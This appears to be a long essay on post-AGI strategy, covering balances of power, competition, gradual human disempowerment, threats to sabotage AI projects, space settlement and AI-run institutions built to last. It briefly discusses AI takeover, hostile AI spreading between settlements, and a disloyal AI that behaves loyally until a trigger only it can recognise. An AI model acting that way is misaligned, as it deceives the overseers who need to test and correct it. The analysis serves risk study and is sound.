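Dismissing the danger requires being fairly confident of all three conditions or almost certain of one. The figures assume that humanity avoids extinction and a takeover by AI. They also assume that uncontrolled competition always leads to an unwanted outcome, which is doubtful. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that competition between companies has made a growing range of goods cheaper, and that competition in science has favoured true ideas. If only half of the worlds without the three conditions had unwanted outcomes, the minimum would be half as high.

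The conditions also have to last. Assadi notes that a world government might rule for a million years and then break up into rival states. It would have lasted only a thousandth of the billion years that Earth may stay habitable.

Uneven growth can upset a balance of power. Britain went from about 1% of world output to about 15% because the Industrial Revolution began there, and Assadi imagines a country that goes from 15% to 95% in a similar way. Its output would have to grow about 108-fold relative to everyone else's. If the rest of the world grew by 2% a year, this would take about 480 years at 3% growth, 62 years at 10% and 19 years at 30%. Nuclear weapons might still protect the weaker states. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its influence. A way to block nuclear missiles would remove that protection.

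### Agreements without a ruler

Rivals can sometimes restrain themselves without a government over them. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, did this in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences and divided the fishing grounds into numbered places. They drew lots for the places, and each fisher moved to the next one every day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots. They also watched one another for cheating.

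States can fail to reach a peaceful settlement even when one would leave both better off. Suppose two countries dispute resources worth 100, both know that the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and a war would destroy 20 of the 100. The first country can expect 48 from fighting and the second 32, so both do better with any peaceful division that gives the first between 48 and 68. They may still fight if they disagree about the odds and neither can prove its strength without revealing military secrets. Even if they agree on the odds, the second country may fight because it fears that the first, once it has 60 of the 100, will use its new strength to demand more.

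Technology might help with both problems. Cryptographic methods could let a country prove one fact about its forces without revealing the rest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI delegates could share secrets in a negotiation, then report only the deal and erase everything else. To make promises more believable, countries could deposit money that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or jointly build machines to enforce it.

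The machines would need to be trustworthy too. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write software that appeared to verify nuclear disarmament but secretly helped one side cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could pretend to dismantle weapons it had kept. Assadi therefore thinks it is too early to be confident that future technology will favour honesty over deception, even among AI systems that can show one another their code.

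Growing wealth may also make peace easier. Assadi quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel as observing that a richer neighbour is more tempting to rob, but a richer robber needs the money less. If γ is 1.5, as in the growth models, and both countries' wealth and the prize grow fourfold, winning the prize adds only half as much well-being as before. But this applies only to beings who value extra wealth less as they get richer, and competition might favour beings who don't.

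### Carlsmith's locusts

Joe Carlsmith, then a senior research analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, discussed this possibility in "Can Goodness Compete?". The talk opened a workshop on the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people can. According to the *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Carlsmith asked whether anyone can compete with "locusts", which want to use all resources to copy themselves as fast as possible.

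Carlsmith separates this from several easier problems. One is that human workers will not be able to compete with advanced AI. Human values could still survive, because those who do the work can serve someone else's values. Parents who hire a guard to protect their children do not have to be good at fighting. In the same way, highly competitive AI systems could defend people and earn money for them to spend on whatever they cared about.

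That arrangement requires AI to pursue the goals people give it, and good goals may be harder to specify than simple ones such as getting more clicks. This disadvantage comes from the difficulty of alignment and might disappear with better methods.

In an arms race, each side builds weapons because the other does, though both would rather spend the money on something else. Both therefore have a reason to agree to stop, and Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will help them do so.

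Good values shouldn't be a handicap in themselves against many opponents. Suppose someone who wants to create happiness competes with an AI that wants only to make paperclips. Both need resources first, so the person can copy everything the AI does until it's time to use them. The AI researcher Paul Christiano named this the strategy-stealing assumption. The two could also agree not to fight, since fighting would waste resources they both want.

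Carlsmith imagines locusts, which don't want anything left over, burning a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy wouldn't copy that strategy, and nobody could persuade the locusts to give it up, because they value the burning itself.

Ordinary moral limits might be a handicap too. Someone who refuses to lie or to cause suffering cannot copy a rival who does both. People who want to protect human bodies have something fragile to defend, and people who stop to think may lose to those who don't. An audience member objected that agents with bad values could just as easily have such handicaps. Carlsmith accepted that picking the one opponent with the greatest advantage was a little like cheating, and that this opponent may never be among the real competitors.

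Even a small handicap would matter eventually. Suppose locusts own 1% of the world's wealth and it grows by 2% a year, while everyone else gives up a tenth of that growth to spend on things they value, so their wealth grows by 1.8%. Locusts would own half of everything after about 2,300 years. If the rates were 20% and 18%, it would take only about 270 years. Faster growth therefore leaves less time to respond. But everyone else would also have become far richer, so their smaller share would do them little harm unless locusts could attack them or outbid them for something scarce, such as land.

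Much therefore depends on whether attack or defence is easier. One commenter on the talk thinks there is perhaps an 80% chance that defence will be easier in space, so ignoring the locusts completely might lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about space warfare.

### Whether to restrain the competitors

Carlsmith's main response is to prevent the dangerous competition. A society could limit reproduction and military power, or forbid anyone to create agents with locust-like values. Carlsmith finds this frightening and compares it to the Greek god Cronus, who ate his children so they could not overthrow him.

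Preventing locusts may also be impossible, because nobody has to create them deliberately. Anyone who starts to value power for its own sake may gain a slight advantage over those who value it only as a means. This can happen within a company or a government as well as between them. An authority that tried to prevent it everywhere would need great foresight and would have to keep its own values from drifting the same way. If it succeeded by stopping all change, it would also end the learning and experiment that people wanted to protect.

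A world full of locusts might be less bleak than it sounds. They would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be intelligent and keep learning. If every mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, they would be conscious. They might cooperate, although Carlsmith doubts they would be kind to the weak. Nobody understands consciousness well enough to rely on any of this. Carlsmith also thinks the chance of a very bad outcome is too high to let competition run freely.

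Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least against locusts. When an audience member compared this to what liberal democracies have done with capitalism, Carlsmith agreed that the answer was not very new and said that people need the right mixture of control from above and freedom from below. Growth depends heavily on how broad the restraint is. A ban on a few kinds of value would leave nearly everyone free to invent and get richer, while general limits on reproduction or technology would not.

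### How states treat their citizens

Competition can also harm people through their own governments. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the political scientist Allan Dafoe added to the saying that technology only opens a door that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". If one group gains an advantage from a new technology, others have to adopt it or risk losing their resources to that group.

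Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, presented joint work with Dafoe at the July 2025 workshop. Their earlier paper with Garfinkel, *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), relates competitive pressure and technology to the internal structure of states. According to Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, MacInnes argued that a society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes, so competition selects among institutions. A technology that seems harmless can therefore make people worse off if it gives an advantage to states that treat them badly.

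Schaeffer, who attended the workshop, could not tell whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. The premises are hard to deny, but they show only that this can happen. How often depends on whether treating people well strengthens or weakens a state, which technology can change. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay, observes that modern weapons have been so expensive that only states with wide popular support could afford enough of them. It suggests that cheap smart weapons and obedient robot soldiers could end states' dependence on that support. The success of liberal states over the past century may therefore be a poor guide to the next one.

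In a reply to MacInnes, Liam Patell of the Centre for the Governance of AI used evolutionary game theory to argue that if there are only two states, there is an equilibrium that preserves their citizens' welfare and in which neither state would gain by changing course alone.

A simple repeated game, different from Patell's, shows how two rival states could restrain each other. Suppose each state gets 3 points a year if both treat their citizens well and 1 if both exploit them. If only one state exploits its citizens, it gets 4 points that year, but the other state responds by exploiting its own citizens for ever after. The first state thus gains 1 point in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. It will therefore keep treating its citizens well if it values next year more than a third as much as this year. This assumes that the first year's advantage isn't enough to conquer the other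 state, but people fear that advanced AI could provide such an advantage.

Restraint is harder to maintain among more states. If each state independently has a 5% chance per generation of abandoning restraint, the chance that none does is 90% with two states, 36% with twenty, and less than 0.01% with 190. For AI, two states may still be a reasonable approximation. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a game between the United States and China. But both countries contain competing companies, and a promise between governments does not bind a company that can move abroad.

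Others doubt that a system of many states can last. Wendt (2003) argues in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* that war becomes increasingly destructive without a central authority, and that this and people's struggle for recognition together produce a world state. In Levine and Modica's model, from *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, powerful societies have an advantage in conflict, and one tends to dominate when outsiders have little influence. In a simple example, the dominant society taxes too heavily, overpays its officials and leaves its people badly off. The rebels most likely to overthrow it are fanatics who care only about power, rather like Carlsmith's locusts.

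Assadi answers such predictions by noting that no state has ever ruled the whole world. But previous conquerors had no AI to govern with, so their failures are weak evidence that a balance will last.

### Losing influence without a war

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how people could lose control of the future even if no state attacks another and no AI seizes power. Economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. People in these roles have influence because they can strike, leave or refuse to fight. If AI takes over the roles, people lose much of that influence.

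Each step could look sensible. A company replaces its staff with AI because its competitors have lower costs. The government comes to depend on taxing AI companies instead of wages, so it listens more to the companies. People get their news and advice from AI, which affects how they vote. Anyone who refuses to take part falls behind, and by the time most people object, they may have little power to change anything.

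People could become richer throughout this process and still be able to afford less land. Suppose the economy grows by 20% a year and human incomes by 2%. After 20 years, people earn about 50% more, but the economy is 38 times larger. If the price of land has risen with the economy, they can buy only 4% as much land as before. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on whether competition from AI could make even basic necessities unaffordable. At a second workshop, in December 2025, Korinek urged people to talk about relative prices instead of assuming that everything will get cheaper.

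A universal basic income might prevent this. Paying $5,000 a year to eight billion people would cost $40 trillion, or about a third of what the world now produces. If output rose tenfold, the same payments would cost only about 3% of it, but people would then have to persuade whoever controlled the wealth to keep paying. They would have a better chance if they secured a legal claim to it while governments and companies still needed them.

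In the more hopeful view, which Carlsmith illustrates with the example of a hired guard, people who own AI systems that faithfully act for them can have influence without working. A listener suggested that markets would also go on serving these people, and Carlsmith replied that markets serve people only to the extent that they have money. The hopeful view therefore depends on laws that protect people's property after they are no longer useful to anyone who might want to take it.

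### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

A balance could end much more suddenly if one state built an AI powerful enough to dominate the rest. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that states have no central authority to protect them, so each relies on its own strength and worries when a rival becomes more powerful. It proposes using this fear to create stability. If one state tried to gain control of the world through AI, others would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking its data centres. Since each state would expect this, none would try. The paper calls this condition "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

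This has some clear advantages. It requires no world government or trust between rivals, and states could still use ordinary AI to cure diseases or run factories. It also relies on action they might take anyway, because a state that expected to lose its independence would have a strong reason to act.

But the threat of sabotage is much weaker than the threat of nuclear retaliation. A state that starts a nuclear war can expect to lose its cities, while one whose AI project is sabotaged may lose only some computers and time. If a state values dominance at ten times what it would lose through sabotage, it gains on average by trying whenever its chance of success is above one in eleven, so its rivals would have to stop more than 91% of attempts to deter it. If it values dominance at a hundred times the loss, they would have to stop more than 99%.

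Rivals would also have to know when to act. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but a company training a dangerous system may look much like one training a useful product. Attacking too early would destroy valuable technology and might start a war, but if rivals wait too long, the AI may already be able to defend itself. The hardware needed to train such a system could also become harder to spot. If it shrinks as fast as Buterin expects, bombing data centres could at best delay the danger.

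States could make the arrangement less dangerous by agreeing to say in advance which projects they would consider a threat, and to let inspectors check that a data centre was doing ordinary work. But those inspections would need much of the trust that deterrence was supposed to replace. Some growth would also have to stop, since the states would be holding back the AI that could speed up research the most.

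Mutual sabotage does not protect against gradual disempowerment. A state would not bomb a rival for replacing its civil servants with software, and would probably hurry to do the same.

### Between domination and erosion

Nora Ammann, one of the July workshop's organisers according to Schaeffer, describes two failures: one actor may come to dominate everyone else, or competition may erode what people value. Measures against either failure can make the other more likely, as the table shows.

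| Measure | Effect on domination by one actor | Effect on erosion by competition |
|---|---|---|
| World government | Creates a position from which somebody could dominate everyone | Could stop it, if the rulers wanted to |
| Enforceable agreements | Help, unless one party controls the enforcement | Help with the practices they cover |
| Strong defence | Protects weak states from strong ones | Removes pressure from outside, but not from rivals at home |
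| Threats to sabotage AI projects | Deter sudden attempts, if rivals can detect them | Do little |
| Spreading AI widely | Makes it harder for one actor to get ahead | May add competitors and make restraint harder |

Enforceable agreements and strong defence look the most promising because each can reduce one problem without worsening the other. Assadi also suggests that promoting coordination may be better than promoting world government. Agreements and defence both permit growth, and agreements could permit nearly all of it if they covered only a few dangerous practices. But they would have to keep up with every new technology, and a single power that got far enough ahead could ignore them.

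Nobody knows how wide the path between the two failures is. If competition usually rewards what people value, it needs only occasional restraint, and an authority with narrow powers could be enough. At the December workshop, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra argued that many human values are fairly convergent, since many animals share them. This suggests that evolution can produce such values more than once. But animals that care for their own young also kill the young of others, so competition may preserve affection within a group without extending it to outsiders or the weak.

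Richard Ngo, another speaker in July, considered what to aim for if powers can't remain roughly equal. Ngo expects future beings to differ enormously in intelligence and power, and wants relations between them to resemble those between parents and children. Parents often care for children who could never compete with them, but parents evolved to do so. People would have to find some other way to make powerful AI systems care about humans.

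After the July workshop, David Duvenaud, one of its organisers, concluded that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible way for human interests to be respected after AGI. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* also reports his fear that the event would suggest experts had the problem under control. Duvenaud did not think humanity was certain to fail, but the best plan still seemed to be to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". His conclusion is more worrying because these meetings set aside the usual problem of alignment. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, the announcement for the December meeting, asks participants to assume that people will be able to control or align advanced AI.

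The December meeting did not produce a plan either. One participant reported that nobody had a good answer to how the world could be nice for humans after AGI, but that people were beginning to agree on useful ways to approach the question. The participant also noticed that people tended to become more hopeful when they saw others working on the problem and less hopeful when they thought about it themselves.

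One question on the programme for a third meeting, in Berkeley in May 2026, was whether any equilibrium could preserve human values that do not help anyone compete. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* lists talks on bargaining at scale, how to pause AGI and military instability, and Christiano's "A typical, reasonably-good future". A reasonably good future is a lower standard than the best feasible one, and a balance of powers may be better suited to it. In MacAskill and Assadi's earlier example, one group with 30% of all resources achieves about 30% of the maximum on its own. The group could keep that 30% without defeating or converting its rivals, but it would have to remain secure without becoming like them.

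## Spreading into space

Distance might let a group stay secure without becoming like its rivals. People who settled far enough away could live as they chose, and many disasters on Earth would never reach them. Space also contains nearly all the matter and energy anyone could ever use. Settlement therefore attracts people who want safety or growth, though some critics think it would be more dangerous than staying on Earth.

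### How much safety dispersal buys

Suppose humanity has ten settlements, each able to survive without supplies from the others and each with an independent 10% risk of destruction per century. The chance of losing all ten in the same century is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If survivors always resettle the lost places before the next century, humanity has about a one in a million chance of dying out within a million years. If nobody resettles them, dispersal only delays extinction. Each settlement has about a 0.5% chance of lasting 5,000 years, so there is only about a 5% chance that any of the ten will.

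Some dangers would threaten every settlement at once. The table adds a shared risk of 1% per century.

| Settlements | Chance per century that independent dangers destroy all of them | Total risk per century, with the shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1.0% |

The second and third settlements provide almost all the benefit. Even a thousand settlements would leave the total risk at 1% per century, and a constant risk eventually makes catastrophe certain.

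Asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and local wars would mostly strike settlements independently, but hostile AI or war between settlements could affect many at once. Settlements that copied the same constitution or ran the same software would also share its flaws. Ord, in a passage that Rendall quotes, warns that if one planet suffers from disease, war, tyranny or bad values, others are somewhat more likely to. Ord considers the risks from unaligned AI and vacuum collapse almost completely correlated across planets. Vacuum collapse is a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at about the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

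Rendall accepts this for vacuum collapse but doubts it for AI, because somebody on another world would have to receive the program and run it before the AI could spread there. A cautious settlement could refuse, which offers some protection against an AI that can only send messages, but less against one that can build spacecraft.

Dispersal therefore helps most against dangers such as natural disasters, which Ord estimates make up a tiny part of the total risk. He concludes that settling space would help, but that humanity would still have to deal with the shared risks directly.

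### How long growth could last

In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky calculates that an economy growing by 2% a year would become about 3 × 10^70 times larger in 8,200 years. Our galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

Energy would run out sooner. Karnofsky cites a calculation in which energy use grows by 2.3% a year, or about tenfold per century. At that rate, humanity would need the Sun's entire output within 1,400 years and the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500. Spreading to the galaxy's other hundred billion or so stars would extend this growth by only 1,100 years.

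Settlers couldn't reach most of those stars in time anyway. Suppose they spread in every direction at a fixed speed v through evenly scattered resources. After t years, they have reached everything within a distance of vt, so

resources = constant × (vt)³

and resources grow at a rate of 3/t a year.

| Years since expansion began | Growth in resources per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 26 years |
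| 1,000 | 0.3% | 260 years |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 2,600 years |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 26,000 years |

Travelling faster does not change these growth rates. Doubling the speed gives settlers eight times the resources at every date, the same increase as about 105 years of growth at 2% a year. Growth with the cube of time is also an upper limit. Most of the galaxy's stars lie in a flat disc, so once settlers have spread through its thickness, their resources grow only with the square of time, at a rate of 2/t a year. If they can reach only about 10^22 stars, as MacAskill supposes, growth in resources must eventually stop.

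A spreading civilisation would gain more each year even as its percentage growth rate fell. After 10,000 years, it would add a hundred times as much each year as after 1,000. It would have room for more and more people, but the average person could not keep getting richer at anything like today's pace.

Knowledge has different limits because everyone can use the same discovery. A larger civilisation with more researchers could therefore learn faster, although a result from a settlement 1,000 light-years away would take 1,000 years to arrive. But Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) predicts that technological change will slow as civilisation approaches technological maturity. Cubic growth would be too slow for safety under the main assumptions of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

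Value might keep growing without more matter if people found better ways to use what they had. Karnofsky tests this in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* with very generous assumptions. Suppose the best second of your life were worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and every atom in the galaxy were a person enjoying a whole year of such seconds. The total would be about 3 × 10^78 times today's output, and 2% annual growth would reach it in about 9,150 years. If growth continued at that rate for another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to become about 20 billion times better.

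Karnofsky doesn't consider this a proof that such growth is impossible, since someone might discover an unimaginably good experience. But growth has been this fast for only a couple of centuries, which is a poor reason to expect it to last another hundred. If the value of each life is limited, total value will eventually grow only as fast as the number of good lives, and so at most in proportion to the cube of time.

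### The case for staying at home

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling space is itself an existential threat. *Not so dark skies*, a reply in The Space Review that defends settlement, describes his view as being that people should either never settle space or wait at least several centuries while they improve their habits. Deudney bases his argument on geopolitics, the study of how states compete for and control territory.

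According to *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*, one of Deudney's worries is that people on Earth could not stop a distant colony from building a hostile AI. No one could then control a danger that a world government might have controlled. Settlers would also need other powerful technology, such as the means to push asteroids away from a planet, which could also be used to push them towards it.

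Deudney also suggests that we may see no aliens because they spread into space and destroyed themselves, or saw the danger and stayed at home. But their absence is weak evidence for this, because we would also see none if there had never been any nearby.

The philosopher Phil Torres reached a similar conclusion from theories of war. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a post on the philosopher John Danaher's blog, quotes Torres on colonisation: "the longer the delay, the better". Bostrom, by contrast, counted every second of delay as a loss of possible lives.

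Hobbes thought that people without a common government would live in fear of one another. Colonies many light-years apart could hardly have a common government, because its orders would take years to arrive and its police much longer. Over thousands of years, their inhabitants might also develop very different beliefs and even bodies. If no colony could tell what the others intended, each might think it safer to strike first. Torres (2018) concludes in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* that settlement could make humanity's annihilation more likely.

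The number of pairs of settlements that could fight rises faster than the number of settlements. Ten settlements make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. If each pair had a 0.1% chance per century of starting a war that destroyed everybody, the risk per century would be 4.4% with ten settlements and over 99% with a hundred. The risk would be much lower if only neighbours were likely to fight. If each of the hundred settlements had six neighbours, there would be 300 pairs and a risk of 26%. That is still very high, so a good reply to this argument has to show that wars would be rarer or less destructive.

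Cirkovic (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls Torres's Hobbesian picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive". Cirkovic agrees that people planning for the far future should consider the risk of vast suffering, but thinks the greater danger is that they will take the sceptics too seriously and so delay or prevent a flourishing future in space.

### Defence between star systems

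As Rendall argues, distance weakens the reasons for war. Settlers would rarely need anything from another star that they could not get more easily nearby. They would also find it hard to plan an attack. An attacker 100 light-years away sees the target as it was a century ago, and a weapon takes at least another century to arrive. The attacker then waits a further century to learn whether it worked.

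But the same delays make it hard to trust anyone. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), which considers wars between alien civilisations, points out that nobody could check a distant civilisation's assurances without going there. It also assumes that no defence works every time. An attacker, however, could not be sure of destroying every habitat on the edges of a star system, or every ship that had already left. Survivors might retaliate, which gives both sides a reason not to start a war.

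*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers an attack by one star system on another when each has a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting a star. It guesses that the defender would need only about a fifth of its energy, and perhaps only a twentieth, to resist an attacker that used all of its own. The defender could surround its system with debris, which would absorb the first shots and give warning of the rest. It could also repair damage with nearby materials, while the attacker would have to send everything across interstellar space.

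Even if this guess is right, a power with more than five similar systems could overwhelm a single system by attacking with all of them. A new settlement would be much more vulnerable, because even a basic swarm might take about 20 years to build. The ratio also applies only to attackers who want to capture a star's energy. An attacker who only wanted to kill the inhabitants could spray the whole system with radiation, and machines might survive to defend it after every human had died. The defensive advantage is therefore a better answer to fears of conquest than to Torres's fear of annihilation.

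Strong defence also has the drawback that outsiders could not stop a settlement from doing something terrible. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) lists three kinds of harm that would remain. Settlers might waste resources in a race for territory, which would favour Carlsmith's locusts. They might also create enormous numbers of suffering beings or, if physics allows it, trigger a disaster that spreads from star to star.

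This last danger limits the benefits of dispersal. Suppose each settlement has an independent 10% risk of destruction per century and a one in a million chance of destroying all the others. The safest number of settlements is six, with a total risk of about 7 in a million. With a million settlements, the risk is 63%. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* gives a chance of about 60% that such disasters are possible and that some kinds of expansion make them inevitable. It also reports that effective altruists roughly agree on a 25% chance that they are a real problem. Nobody has evidence that vacuum collapse or most of the other candidates can happen.

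If they can, settlers would need to agree on rules before they left. Forethought explains that people might not learn of a crime in another galaxy for millions of years, and would then have little reason to punish it. Before departure, everyone is still close enough to negotiate and inspect one another's ships. Forethought proposes that every probe carry an AI to enforce a few basic rules, though this works only if nobody can corrupt the AI.

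### Whether the first mover could take everything

Agreements made before departure would also have to specify who owns what. If defence is easy, peaceful settlers would be protected from conquest, but whoever first occupies a star system may also keep it for ever. Forethought notes that "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest.

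The first contest would probably be over the Sun's energy output, which is about a billion times what reaches Earth. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) warns that a country or company that captured much of this energy could outgrow all the others without using force.

A small lead might be enough because solar collectors can power the mines and factories that make more collectors. In a 31-year plan by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, builders would mine 99% of the material in the last four years. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* estimates that a rival who started four years late would need 80 times the leader's original investment to catch up, or $40 billion if the leader began with $500 million. The leader could also put collectors closer to the Sun and block everyone else's sunlight.

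Readers of the essay raised some good objections. One argued that countries able to build self-replicating factories would already be racing to use them on Earth, so nobody would wait four years to start. Another pointed out that most of the technology does not exist, and that developing it would take an effort larger than the Apollo programme and therefore hard to hide. The essay gives only about a 20% chance that somebody could build a swarm in secret for a while.

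A leader might also try to trap everyone else on Earth by filling its orbits with debris. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) finds that this would be difficult. At present, debris would destroy about one in two million spacecraft leaving through low orbit. Even after a severe chain of accidental collisions, about 78% would get through, so each successful trip would cost about 28% more. Blocking ordinary launches might take a million tons of debris in the worst sizes and orbits, while all human-made objects now in orbit total nearly 15,000 tons. Better shielding could probably protect spacecraft even then, and nobody could put so much debris into orbit secretly.

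Beyond the solar system, a head start may matter less than speed. Suppose one power sends out probes at half the speed of light, and a year later another sends probes that are 1% faster. The later probes overtake the first after about 50 light-years, so the first power reaches only about one in 8,000 of the stars within 1,000 light-years before its rival does. This makes it harder for one early starter to take the galaxy, but it also gives every power a reason to burn more energy to go slightly faster.

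Whoever controlled the Sun's energy could probably win such a race. Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's output could send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to every other galaxy within reach. Rules about mining and solar power may therefore matter more than rules about starships.

### Who may claim what

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space but does not make clear which private uses of resources it allows. American law lets companies keep and sell what they mine. The Moon Agreement would have created an international system to manage resources and share the benefits. According to Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, only 17 countries had ratified it, and Saudi Arabia has withdrawn. The main spacefaring countries never joined, partly because the L5 Society, an American group that supported space settlement, campaigned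 against it.

Companies may gain powers that nobody deliberately gave them. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) compares today's launch companies with the chartered companies that once governed colonies. Governments that depend on one company for access to space are reluctant to regulate it, especially when competing with other countries. In the historical cases, reform usually came only after a crisis.

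Forethought would keep the question open for now. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests an explicit temporary ban on settling space or acquiring its resources. Forethought also considers weaker measures, such as requiring many countries to approve each large claim. One option is a rule that takes effect only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's, so companies would have little reason to fight it today. A new treaty could also forbid travel beyond the solar system without international agreement, except for scientific missions.

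Countries might accept such rules most easily while expansion into space still seems remote. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* argues that long delays may require more cooperation than is feasible, and that it is more promising to decide ahead of time how to allocate property and resolve disputes. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* suggests starting with the existing treaty, by persuading governments to interpret it as ruling out "seizers keepers".

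Dividing everything equally would not guarantee lasting equality if people could sell their shares. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a recommended scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, people receive claims to distant resources and some buy up other people's galaxies. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* compares this to Russia in the 1990s, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and a few owners took control. It proposes making the shares impossible to sell, or dividing up only the first 1,000 light-years now and each more distant shell later. It notes that the AI Futures Project has suggested a similar scheme, which would hand out a tenth of all resources immediately, another tenth after a hundred years, another after a thousand, and the rest later.

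Distributing in stages would give people a chance to correct mistakes, but one reader pointed out that people could copy themselves to get more shares. *On owning galaxies* doubts that ownership claims would mean anything in a world with advanced AI. AI systems might respect one another's property to avoid war, but they would have no need to respect humans' property.

### What a ban would cost

A ban on leaving the solar system would reduce growth very little. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, the Sun alone could meet demand for 1,400 years. A civilisation that waited 1,000 years before expanding would have only 3% fewer resources 100,000 years from now than one that left at once.

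A ban on using the solar system's own resources could restrict growth much more, because it would hold energy use to roughly the sunlight that reaches Earth. At 2.3% annual growth, people would not reach that limit for about 400 years, so a ban of a few decades would hardly matter. But if advanced AI made energy use double every year, they would reach it in about 13 years. Without a ban, the doubling could continue for another 30 years. Such a short ban would therefore restrict growth only if growth were very fast, which is also when a small lead would be most dangerous.

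Either ban would have to allow some dispersal. The first few settlements provide nearly all the protection, so governments could permit two or three small, self-sufficient ones while still banning large-scale claims to asteroids or sunlight.

Enforcement would be hardest far from Earth. Inspectors can watch launch sites, but collectors about a millimetre thick would be almost invisible from Earth if they were edge-on to it. A company could describe the rest of the hardware as mining equipment. Inspectors would need access to the mines before the first factory began to copy itself.

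## Institutions that AI could keep unchanged for very long periods

An AI that enforced rules on distant settlers would have to keep the same goals for thousands or millions of years, with nobody nearby to correct it. A few human institutions have lasted for thousands of years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue any of a wide variety of goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

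Governments have changed in the past for several reasons. Foreigners conquered some of them, as the Spanish and their local allies conquered the Aztec empire about a century after it was founded. Leaders died, and their successors had different ideas. New technology favoured new values: farming encouraged hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism spread. An institution run by AI, with no rivals and little left to invent, might avoid all of these causes of change. Removing only one would not make much difference. An analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

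### Storing the goals and carrying them out

The institution first needs an exact record of its goals. A written constitution leaves much to interpretation, but a computer could store a whole mind, either an emulated human brain or an AI designed to judge new cases. People could then ask the mind what it would decide.

Computers can protect such a record by comparing several copies and correcting any bits that differ from the majority. Suppose the record has a trillion bits, each bit in each copy has a one in a million chance of flipping in a year, and the computer makes these corrections once a year. With three copies, about three billion errors would go uncorrected in a billion years. With nine copies, the chance of even one error would be about one in eight million. The copies have to fail independently, so the institution would keep them far apart.

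Even a perfect record has no effect unless someone follows it. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore have AI do every task the institution needs to survive, so that the institution never depended on people with other aims. They think aligning this AI would be easier than aligning AI in a commercial race, because human-level ability would be enough and an institution without rivals could use slow and expensive methods. Small differences between the AI's values and its makers' might not matter, since the AI could enforce a weapons ban well without agreeing with them about every borderline case.

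Keeping the AI aligned could be harder, because an AI that acts in the world has to learn, and learning might change its goals. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original AI, explain the situation to each in a different way, and let them discuss it and vote. For everyday work, copies that had learned little could supervise copies that had learned more. Testers would need to examine the AI's internal workings as well as its behaviour, because a disloyal AI could behave loyally until it received a signal that testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number.

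If some argument kept changing the AI's values, a cautious institution could avoid that argument. It could even stop all philosophy, or all new technology, to prevent unfamiliar situations from ever arising. Values are therefore easiest to preserve in a society that has stopped learning, which would be the kind of plateau Bostrom counts as a catastrophe.

### Preventing disruption

The institution also has to survive disasters and enemies. Finnveden and colleagues assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. An asteroid or supervolcano threatens people mainly by filling the sky with dust, which kills crops, but AI could run on nuclear power until the dust cleared. The institution could also build loyal AI systems that far outnumber the people who could rebel.

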